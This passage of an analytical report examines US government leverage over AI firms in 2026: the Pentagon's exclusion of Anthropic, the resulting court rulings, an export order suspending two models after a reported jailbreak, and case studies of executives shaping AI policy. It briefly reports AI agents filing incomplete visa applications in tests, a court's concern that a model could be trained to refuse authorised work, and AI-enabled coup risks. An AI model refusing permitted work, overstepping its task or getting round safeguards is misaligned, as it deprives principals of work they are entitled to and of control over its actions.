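A supplier has leverage over a customer when switching is expensive. Suppose an agency pays $20 million a year for one company's model, and switching to a rival would cost $30 million in new software, testing and training. The supplier could raise its price by $5 million a year for five years, and the agency would still lose less by staying. The supplier could instead insist on a contract term that the agency dislikes as much as that price increase.

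Classified work makes it harder for an agency to switch AI suppliers. A replacement model needs approval for closed networks, and its maker needs cleared staff. Cloud providers and the Pentagon tested each new version of Claude before anyone could use it in operations. If officials need the supplier's advice to run such tests, they also depend on the supplier to tell them whether a rival's model is good enough. Few companies have both a capable enough model and the clearances, so an agency that quarrels with one has only two or three others to choose from.

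The Pentagon had come to depend on Anthropic. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September 2026 that being "solely reliant on one model" had been a mistake, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). He feared being left with a supplier that had fallen behind its competitors.

Public contract records show little of this. They list each contract's maximum value, the sum committed, the dates and whether the agency invited competing bids, so repeated renewals without competition would be a sign of dependence. But the Pentagon used Claude largely through other companies' platforms, and the payments may appear under those companies' names. Classified purchases may not appear at all. The records also don't show how long a replacement would take or whom officials ask for technical advice. Migration plans, test results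 and testimony from the staff who run the systems would be better evidence of both.

### The limits that Anthropic kept

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for these agencies were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could enforce these two limits only through the contract, because it could neither see what the Pentagon asked Claude nor shut down a model the Pentagon had installed.

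In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all its restrictions except those on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

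Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would have a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The threats conflict, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. The second also suggests that the Pentagon valued Claude highly.

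Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Read literally, the ban would have covered Amazon and Google, which sell to the military and supply Anthropic with computing power.

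Civilian agencies obeyed, with GSA and the Office of Personnel Management cutting off Claude immediately and the Treasury, the State Department and others following within days. The dollar deals had evidently not made these agencies dependent enough to resist or delay. More than 100 corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company told the court that, if the measures stood, it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, many times the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement.

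Michael's case against Anthropic rested partly on control during operations. He said that in December 2025 its leaders expected the Pentagon to phone them for permission to make an exception to a limit. He also said that an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation. The company did not try to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection. Even so, a commander could reasonably worry about needing a supplier's approval for an exception in the middle of a war. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael was still exchanging contract drafts with Amodei and wrote that they were "very close".

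### Conflicting rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco suspended the measures challenged in her court. On 8 April, the appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend the designation made under the other law. Its judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

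Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. The law in her case concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a military system, and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, which it based largely on the company's public criticism. Lin found that officials had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a hearing and gone beyond what the statute allowed. She also ruled against nine agencies for how they had cut the company off. But she rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she stressed that the Pentagon could choose whichever supplier it liked.

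In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for a think tank founded by former Trump officials, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. There is a democratic argument for his view, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei. But the Pentagon could have protected its authority without threatening Anthropic's private customers. It could have bought from another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

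On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse authorised work, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority accepted that the company might have noble intentions but held that the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The majority had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, which concerned a different statute. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate a model already in use. The majority considered it enough that the company trains Claude and could in theory supply an altered update.

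The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for the department, but other federal agencies may still buy it. The ruling could matter to other developers because they also train their models to refuse some requests. The technology trade group CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, called the decision troubling and argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that it widens what can count as a supply chain risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government replied that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, as Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

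In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the D.C. Circuit to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

### What the rivals gained

Within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. By September, according to Vincent, the military was using ChatGPT and xAI's Grok in Maven, a Palantir system for analysing battlefield data, and both models had been added to GenAI.mil. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok faster than either. He had led the fight with Anthropic, so his praise for its replacements is not neutral. He gave no figures for what the Pentagon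 was paying OpenAI and xAI.

OpenAI says that its Pentagon contracts also forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These limits sound very similar to the ones over which Anthropic lost its place. OpenAI's wording may forbid only what the law already forbids, which would make it compatible with Hegseth's clause. The Pentagon may have cared less about the limits than about who would interpret them, or, as Lin concluded, it may have wanted to punish a critic. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and said that the Pentagon disliked his company partly because it had not supported Trump. Amodei is a competitor with a grievance, and the full contracts would be better evidence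 than his memo or OpenAI's summary.

The migration also gives a rough measure of the Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic, which was real but temporary. In March the Pentagon's chief information officer told departments to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, a deadline of 1 September. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. On that schedule the move would take about seven months, which is short for a military computing project but a long time to depend on a supplier that the government calls a security threat.

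Users may have borne some of the harm. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government platform, which cannot run AI agents or connect to email, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well the replacement models perform.

### The order that shut off Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even if nothing leaves the country. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

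The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. According to *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026), the company described the method as asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also do. It warned that holding every developer to this standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

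All of this is Anthropic's account, and the company had an interest in playing down the problem. Officials may have had evidence they left out of the letter. A government that discovers a serious flaw in a widely used model also needs some way to act within hours. But Anthropic had tested the safeguards with government experts before the launch, and it learned of the order without a hearing or a written explanation. If officials had applied the same standard to GPT-5.5, the order would look more like a safety rule and less like pressure on one company.

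Nvidia had spent months persuading officials to use their power over export licences in its favour. Officials used the same kind of power against Anthropic in a single letter, and the company had to withdraw a commercial product from all its customers on the evening the letter arrived. Although Anthropic had spent a record amount on lobbying that quarter, it complied with the order, which it called a misunderstanding.

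The government still wanted Anthropic's technology after the designation. In April, weeks later, Amodei discussed Mythos with senior White House officials, and press reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had started using an early version. By 1 December, approved public-sector security teams could use a later version, Mythos 5.2, on Amazon's cloud for government customers, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Some participants in an earlier pilot had reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws in four months. Anthropic has not published how serious those flaws were or how many have been fixed, so the number is weak evidence of the model's value, though it helps explain why officials would want to keep access to a company the Pentagon had excluded.

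### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC can put pressure on AI companies without being their customer. It can order a company to produce documents and testimony before accusing it of anything, and a settlement with the FTC can restrict a business for up to 20 years. Even if the FTC's 2026 investigation of leading AI companies ends without a charge, the investigation will take up executives' time and let officials see internal decisions that the companies would prefer to describe through their lobbyists.

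Whether that amounts to accountability or political control depends on how the commission uses its powers. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, worries about rules that shield large developers, which is a conventional reason to investigate. But he also helps lead Trump's Super Intelligence Force, and in March 2025 Trump dismissed the commission's two Democratic members, who might have objected publicly to a politically motivated case. The commission would appear less political if it asked the same questions of companies that Trump likes and companies he has attacked, and more political if it dropped a case soon after a donation or a change in the company's public position.

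States can put pressure on AI companies independently of the federal government. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices on 16 November, and the company called the suit unfair. A president who wanted to protect a favoured developer could not simply order a state to withdraw its case.

### Who depends on whom

One interpretation is that AI companies are gaining leverage over the state. If so, officials would keep renewing contracts without competition, accept terms they had called unacceptable, or abandon a ban because no other model could do the work. The Pentagon's reliance on a single model in 2025 and the continued federal interest in Mythos fit this interpretation. But the Pentagon moved most of its classified work to other suppliers, and a failure to do so would have been much stronger evidence.

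The other reading is that the state is gaining power over the companies. If so, companies would drop restrictions or stop criticising the government after a threat, and officials would grant licences to those that cooperate. Hegseth's ultimatum, the threat to Anthropic's customers and the Fable order show that officials are able and willing to put strong pressure on companies. But Anthropic kept its two limits and went to court, and one judge ruled in its favour. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, which suggests that the threat had not silenced everyone in the industry.

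Public disputes are a biased sample, because a company that gives in quietly doesn't sue. The best evidence of the government's influence over AI companies might therefore be in contracts that never made the news. Researchers could compare each company's terms before and after February 2026. If other suppliers removed limits on surveillance or weapons soon after Anthropic's exclusion, fear of similar treatment would be a plausible explanation, especially if internal messages mentioned the case. If they kept or tightened their limits and the Pentagon still bought from them, the threat would look weaker.

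The state could also use the companies' systems to concentrate its own power, a risk described in theories of AI-enabled coups. Both of Anthropic's limits concerned work that has traditionally required many people, such as analysts who watch citizens and soldiers who fire weapons, any of whom could refuse. Buying from several suppliers keeps the Pentagon from depending on any one company, but it also means that one company's refusal no longer prevents such uses. Protection then has to come from the law and from people outside the chain of command. Warning signs would include secret legal opinions that widen what counts as lawful surveillance, or systems whose logs neither judges nor members of Congress can inspect. Neither the contract dispute nor the lawsuits have shown that the government has used AI for mass surveillance of Americans.

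The two readings can both be true, since a company might win lenient rules and large contracts on condition that it supplies whatever the president wants. So far the government has been able to replace or restrict a single company within months. Doing without all of them would be much harder, but the companies could use that leverage only by refusing the same thing at the same time. In February 2026 OpenAI signed its deal on the day Anthropic lost its place.

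## Case studies of decisions that AI executives tried to change

Spending records, appointments and contracts show that AI executives try to influence governments, but they rarely show whether an attempt changed what a government did. A case study examines one decision closely enough to judge whether executives changed it, using drafts, dates, phone calls and the accounts of people involved.

### Four tests of influence

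A claim that an executive changed a decision needs four kinds of evidence:

- What the executive wanted. A statement from before the decision is best, because people often say afterwards that they wanted whatever happened.
- Contact. The executive, or someone acting for him, must have reached a person who could affect the outcome.
- The order of events. A phone call made after a decision can't have caused it.
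- What would probably have happened otherwise.

The last is the hardest to establish. Suppose an executive calls a president to oppose a proposal, and the president then rejects it. If he was already 90% likely to reject it, the call raised the chance of rejection by at most ten percentage points. If he was 90% likely to approve it, the call could have raised the chance of rejection by as much as 90 points. Newspapers would report the same call and rejection in both cases. Evidence of what officials had planned, such as a finished draft or a signing date, helps to tell the cases apart.

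Most accounts of the 2026 cases come from people who spoke to reporters anonymously, so three newspapers that agree may have interviewed the same official. Officials who lost an argument have a reason to blame a rival's phone call, and lobbyists have a reason to exaggerate their success. Evidence counts as strong here if several accounts indicate that a case meets the first three tests and there is a good indication of what would have happened otherwise. It is moderate if one test is in doubt, and weak if the claim depends mainly on timing or on the word of someone who benefits from it.

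### The executive order on testing AI models

In spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model, which can find and exploit software flaws, alarmed White House officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent feared that AI-led cyberattacks could severely disrupt the banks, according to the Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. A White House team spent months negotiating an executive order on AI oversight and consulted a range of industry executives.

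The industry won its largest concession before the final day. Engadget's *Trump postpones AI oversight executive order* says the order would originally have required companies to share advanced models with the government before launch, but officials later made this voluntary. The last draft explicitly ruled out government licensing. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026), which cites The New York Times, developers would have provided their models between 14 and 90 days before release. Agencies would have used that time to look for risks to banks, utilities and national security systems.

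Trump was due to sign the order on Thursday 21 May but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. He told reporters that he disliked parts of the text and did not want to endanger the American lead over China (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*, Associated Press).

David Sacks, who had given up his post as Trump's AI adviser two months earlier, apparently changed his position on the draft order overnight. According to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*, which summarises reports by The Washington Post and Politico, three officials had briefed Sacks on the draft and he had indicated that he could accept it. Late on Wednesday he began to object that a voluntary system could become compulsory in practice and that a future administration could abuse it. On Thursday morning he phoned Trump without telling even his own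 staff. The Journal adds that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, told others that Sacks had persuaded the president.

The evidence that Sacks caused the postponement is strong. Several newspapers describe the call, and it came before Trump's announcement. There is also unusually good evidence that the event would otherwise have gone ahead, because the White House had sent invitations and some executives were already travelling to Washington. The main reservation is that the accounts may come from the same few officials, who had worked on the order and were angry to lose it. In its statement to the Journal, the White House defended its AI policy in general terms and did not address the call. Trump's explanation is compatible with the reports, since Sacks could have persuaded him that the text was bad.

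The evidence that Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk helped cause the postponement is less clear. It is moderate for Zuckerberg and weak for Musk. The Decoder says that both men called Trump between Wednesday evening and Thursday morning to warn that reviews would slow development. But the Greek news site Enikos, which relays the Post's article, says they spoke with him on Thursday afternoon, which would be too late because Trump had announced the postponement that morning. Enikos may have mistranslated the article, but it also reports that Musk, replying on X after the article appeared, said he spoke to Trump after the decision and did not know what was in the order.

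The postponement lasted less than two weeks. Wiles and Bessent urged Trump to reconsider, and in early June he signed a shorter version. It asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Some companies had wanted 14 days, while OpenAI's lobbyist Chris Lehane had broadly supported the original plan. Sacks's call seems to have helped cut the maximum review from 90 days to 30, but it did not stop the policy. Participation was voluntary in both versions.

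The order also left many details open. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies met officials at the White House to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI developers were unhappy with the secrecy. A large company at such a meeting can learn what officials expect, and perhaps change it, before its smaller competitors know the rules are being discussed.

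### The industry-funded regulator

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body to test frontier models before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the stockbrokers' industry body. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* sets out the terms. AI companies would pay for the body, but most of its board would be independent experts. It would test for risks such as cyberattack, biological weapons and deception. At first, companies would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, passing them would become a condition of selling a frontier model in the United States, wherever its developer was based. Start-ups and academic projects would be exempt.

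Hassabis had spent months briefing the administration, rival companies and European officials, and his essay quickly attracted support. Sam Altman and Satya Nadella backed the idea. Dario Amodei agreed that models needed outside checks but wanted a federal agency with legal power to block them, like the one that regulates aviation. Musk called the plan "a thoughtful framework overall" and a good starting point for discussions.

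Hassabis also seems to have influenced the administration. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* cites two people who had seen a draft order for a self-regulatory body of this kind, which circulated inside the administration within weeks of his essay. Officials may have had the same idea independently, since FINRA is a familiar model and Bessent knew the financial industry well. The evidence that Hassabis put the proposal on the agenda is therefore moderate.

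By late August the draft had stalled. According to the Journal, Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Musk had each told Trump that they were worried about who would sit on the body and that it could concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They said they preferred the administration's existing approach. Many other executives supported the plan, but Trump did not agree to set up the body.

The evidence is strongest for Zuckerberg's part. Gold (2026) also wrote in CNN's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that he reportedly advised Trump against the idea, and Politico reported the August call in which he warned about delays to new models. Trump placed that call, so Zuckerberg was at least partly answering a question. The claim about Huang's private conversation rests on the Journal's reporting, but his public statements are consistent with it. According to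 CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*, in September he called warnings about AI "irresponsible" and thanked Trump, who had phoned him on stage, for "seeing through" them. He made those remarks after the draft had stalled, so they are evidence of what he wanted but not of why Trump decided as he did.

Musk's position is harder to reconcile with the Journal's account, because he had publicly praised the plan a few weeks earlier. He may have changed his mind, or he may have liked the idea of outside tests but not the prospect of competitors running them. He could also still have wanted to change a "starting point". Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint about competitors, accusing the large American developers of forming a "cartel". Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*,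 had already advised regulators to watch for lobbying that keeps new companies out of the market.

Trump might not have approved the regulator without these conversations. He had refused a voluntary review in May, and in September he said that the only AI regulation the country needed was a "strong and smart president". Vice President Vance also distrusted companies that asked for rules. But Trump had signed a reduced order in June after his aides pressed him, and they might have persuaded him again. There is moderate evidence that the three executives contributed to the outcome, but only weak evidence that it depended on them.

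After his refusal, OpenAI confirmed in September that it was still working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The companies could set one up themselves, subject to antitrust law, but could not make other developers submit to its tests. Hassabis needed the government for the second stage, which would have made the tests compulsory.

### The White House Accord

Zuckerberg had more success with a proposal of his own. Ashley Gold's Semafor article *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (2026) traces the White House Accord to a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Huang and circulated a draft. Huang helped gather support for it before Trump's lunch with technology executives on 29 September.

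Five people familiar with the meeting confirmed the account to Politico and described Zuckerberg as the accord's chief architect, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Two of them said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" that the whole industry could agree on.

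SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed. Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The one-page document covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. It asks each company to establish four layers of protection:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevents them from breaking into computer systems.
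2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and negotiate what the auditor examines. Two companies could both report a successful audit after very different tests. The signatories promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, which might narrow those differences.

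The accord is unenforceable because it is not a law or regulation and sets no penalties or deadlines. Trump called it "morally binding". The FTC, which polices deceptive business practices, might still take action against a company that publicly claimed to follow the accord but didn't. But a company that openly withdrew would not be breaking any rule. The table compares the accord with the earlier proposals.

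| Proposal | Who examines the models | Time before release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft order, May 2026 | Federal agencies | Up to 90 days | Voluntary; never signed |
| Executive order, June 2026 | Federal government | Up to 30 days | Voluntary; signed |
| Hassabis's standards body | Industry-funded body with a mostly independent board | Up to 30 days | Voluntary, then compulsory; not adopted |
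| White House Accord, September 2026 | Company teams and auditors hired by the company | None specified | Voluntary; six companies signed |

The evidence that Zuckerberg shaped the accord is strong, because two news organisations describe his role in similar terms, he defended the result in public, and he circulated a draft before anyone signed. It is less clear what his work prevented. Trump had already declined to create a regulator, and the Journal had reported before the dinner that Johnson was helping to arrange a meeting between the president and AI executives. Without Zuckerberg's draft, the lunch might have produced a different, perhaps vaguer, voluntary pledge, or nothing.

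On the same day, Trump signed two executive orders, neither of which required safety tests. One directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" where the law allows, and the other concerned a government website, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

Since then, officials have tried to add detail to the accord. The administration's Super Intelligence Force first met in mid-October. It told AI developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its chairman, Jay Clayton, gave one incident as a reason to consider making such reports compulsory: Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests between May and August (MeriTalk,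 2026). Clayton said that a developer is responsible if its product hacks a website.

On 3 December officials met representatives of the six companies and announced deadlines, which the accord had lacked. By the end of 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how its controls will work. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet, according to CNA. Publishing the auditors' names, instructions and findings would let outsiders judge whether the audits are serious. The milestones do not mention publication, so a company could meet them all without disclosing any test results.

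### Federal preemption of state AI laws

AI companies have sought preemption for longer than they have sought any of these White House measures, and with less success. In March 2025, OpenAI asked for relief from state AI bills in its public submission on the administration's AI Action Plan. The finished plan, released that July, proposed considering a state's AI rules when awarding federal money, according to *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy. OpenAI made its request before the government acted, but other companies made similar requests, and Republican officials had their own reasons to oppose state regulation.

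The industry's supporters in Congress failed twice in 2025 to block state AI laws. They first proposed a ten-year moratorium, which the Senate rejected after governors and state attorneys general from both parties objected. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed the moratorium as too blunt, so senators could not assume that the leading developers agreed. Republican leaders then tried to add a provision overriding state AI laws to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, but gave up in December.

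Trump issued his executive order against state AI laws that month. In it, he created the litigation task force, threatened broadband funding, and told Sacks and Michael Kratsios to draft a federal bill that would leave child-safety laws alone. The task force can argue that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law, but only a judge can strike the law down. States may still hesitate to pass a law if they expect a costly lawsuit or the loss of a grant. That effect would be visible only in bills that legislators weaken or abandon.

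There is moderate evidence that industry pressure contributed to the order. Sacks and several companies had pressed for it, but Trump had publicly supported a single national standard, so it is hard to say how much persuading he needed. The two defeats in Congress are easier to interpret. The companies had money, access and the president's support, but could not get a majority of senators to vote for the moratorium.

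In June 2026 OpenAI made a more detailed case for federal rules in *A blueprint for a federal framework*. The blueprint argues that the national government has abilities no private company can replicate, including access to classified intelligence, secure computing and expertise in biological and nuclear threats. States mostly lack these too, so the argument supports giving Washington the main role in testing for such threats. It is a weaker reason to stop states from regulating chatbots for children or AI in hiring, because regulating these doesn't require classified intelligence.

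OpenAI published the blueprint in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that a draft of the bipartisan Great American AI Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, appeared at around the same time. Altman's meetings probably came too late to affect the first draft, because congressional staff usually work on a bill for weeks or months. Comparing later versions with OpenAI's proposals would be a better test of his influence than the timing.

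*The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reports that by October the industry was preparing for a Democratic Congress. After the midterms, a preemption bill in the new Congress will need Democratic leaders to schedule it, 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. To get a national standard, companies may have to accept stricter federal rules or a federal minimum that states can exceed. Until Congress acts, the main federal threats to state laws are the task force's lawsuits and the pressure on state funding.

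### State laws in California and Illinois

California's AB 1064 would have kept AI chatbots away from children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of causing certain harms. Two industry groups that work with OpenAI, Chamber of Progress and TechNet, lobbied against the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, and the Revolving Door Project says he did so because of the industry's opposition.

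Newsom gave a different reason, that the bill was so broad it might in effect ban minors from using these tools. He also signed a narrower chatbot law that day. Industry groups had made a similar argument, and he may have taken it from them or reached it himself. The evidence that these groups influenced him is moderate. The evidence that OpenAI did is weaker, because a trade group speaks for many companies, and a member may not have asked for every position the group takes.

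California voters can also pass laws directly if a campaign collects enough signatures to put a measure on the ballot. After the veto, Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, proposed a ballot measure on AI and children. OpenAI proposed its own, and in January 2026 the two agreed on a joint version. OpenAI founded and funded the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, a committee to build support for the compromise. Critics called this astroturfing, or presenting a company's campaign as a grassroots movement.

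The compromise is strong evidence that OpenAI influenced the proposal, because Common Sense Media had already drafted a version without the company and then replaced it with one that OpenAI accepted. OpenAI's competing measure gave it bargaining power. If California voters approve two conflicting measures, the one with more votes prevails, so an advocacy group facing a rich opponent could lose even if most voters approved its proposal. OpenAI gained a direct part in writing the joint text, which may have been better or worse for children than the original.

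OpenAI and Anthropic also backed AI laws that California adopted in 2026, and Amodei says that Anthropic helped to pass laws in California, New York and Illinois. Illinois's audit law could matter more than a disclosure law, because an auditor can check whether a company's description of its safety work is true. The companies' endorsements probably reflect what they wanted or would at least accept, but they are weak evidence of influence, because a company may endorse a bill only once it expects the bill to pass.

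Some attempts to influence state governments involve officials who enforce laws rather than write them. According to the Revolving Door Project, Anthropic gave $250,000 to the Republican Attorneys General Association in May 2026, while attorneys general from both parties were taking action against AI companies over harm to users. The donation may have gained Anthropic goodwill or introductions, but the project's account doesn't connect it to any decision to drop or soften a case.

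### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Its draft put strict duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring or medical devices, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. As those models improved, legislators considered treating them as high-risk too, because customers could use them for almost anything.

In September 2022, OpenAI sent EU officials a paper objecting to part of the draft AI Act. The paper, which TIME published in June 2023, argued that GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, was not high-risk in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave.

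In late 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models and suggested codes of conduct instead. France and Germany each had a young AI company to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and both companies had argued against strict rules for models. The European Parliament insisted on legal obligations.

The final law, adopted in 2024, gave each side part of what it wanted. General-purpose models are not automatically high-risk, as OpenAI had asked. But every developer of such a model must, among other things, publish a summary of the model's training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.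 Free and open models are exempt from some of the general duties unless they pose systemic risk.

OpenAI's case passes the first three tests well, because its paper is dated, addressed to officials and specific. The rule on high-risk models also matches its request. However, many legislators and other companies also wanted the law to regulate uses more strictly than tools, so the evidence that OpenAI itself changed the outcome is moderate. There is moderate evidence that Mistral and Aleph Alpha influenced their governments' position, but much weaker evidence that this changed the final law, since the binding rules they opposed survived.

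Companies had another chance to influence the details when the EU drew up a code of practice explaining how to meet the new duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the law and show by other means that it does. Microsoft and Amazon have no equivalent duty under the White House Accord, because it is not backed by a law.

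### Why blocking has been easier than creating

A new rule usually needs several people to agree, while an opponent may need to persuade only one of them to refuse. Hassabis, for example, had to win over many officials, but his opponents could speak to Trump. Suppose a proposal must pass four stages, such as staff agreement, legal review, senior advisers' support and the president's signature. If each stage independently has an 80% chance of success, the proposal has about a 41% chance overall. An opponent who reduces the chance at the last stage to 20% cuts the overall chance to about 10%, even if everyone else still supports the plan.

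The same logic works against companies when they need a new law. Congress would have to pass a statute to preempt state rules, so governors, senators and child-safety groups had many opportunities to stop it. Companies that oppose state laws also have to deal with 50 legislatures, and a friendly president cannot order any of them to drop a bill.

The accord is an exception to the pattern because Zuckerberg created something, and it took him only about a week. It was easy to create because the companies chose their own auditors, no agency had to give up authority, and Congress did not have to vote. Some of the six signatories would probably not have signed a proposal with penalties.

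People with direct access to Trump could change a decision quickly, but the next person to speak to him could reverse it. Sacks stopped the May order with one call, and Wiles and Bessent restored part of it within two weeks. In June the government made Anthropic withdraw two models within one evening, although Anthropic's executives were in regular contact with the White House. European companies had to persuade national governments, the Parliament and the Commission, so a single conversation could achieve less, but a rule that got through this process was harder to undo.

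Executives also limited one another's influence. OpenAI supported the May order that Sacks stopped, and Google's proposal failed after the leaders of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX opposed it. The companies disagreed, so it is misleading to say that "the AI industry" got what it wanted. But these disputes don't necessarily protect the public, because two opposing groups of companies can still end up with a policy that suits both, as when all six signatories accepted the accord.

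None of the cases shows a company using a political victory to widen its technical lead, as the feedback loop would require. A shorter review helps every developer that takes part. Blocking the regulator may have protected Meta and xAI from tests over which their rivals had strong influence, but it also spared those rivals compulsory testing.

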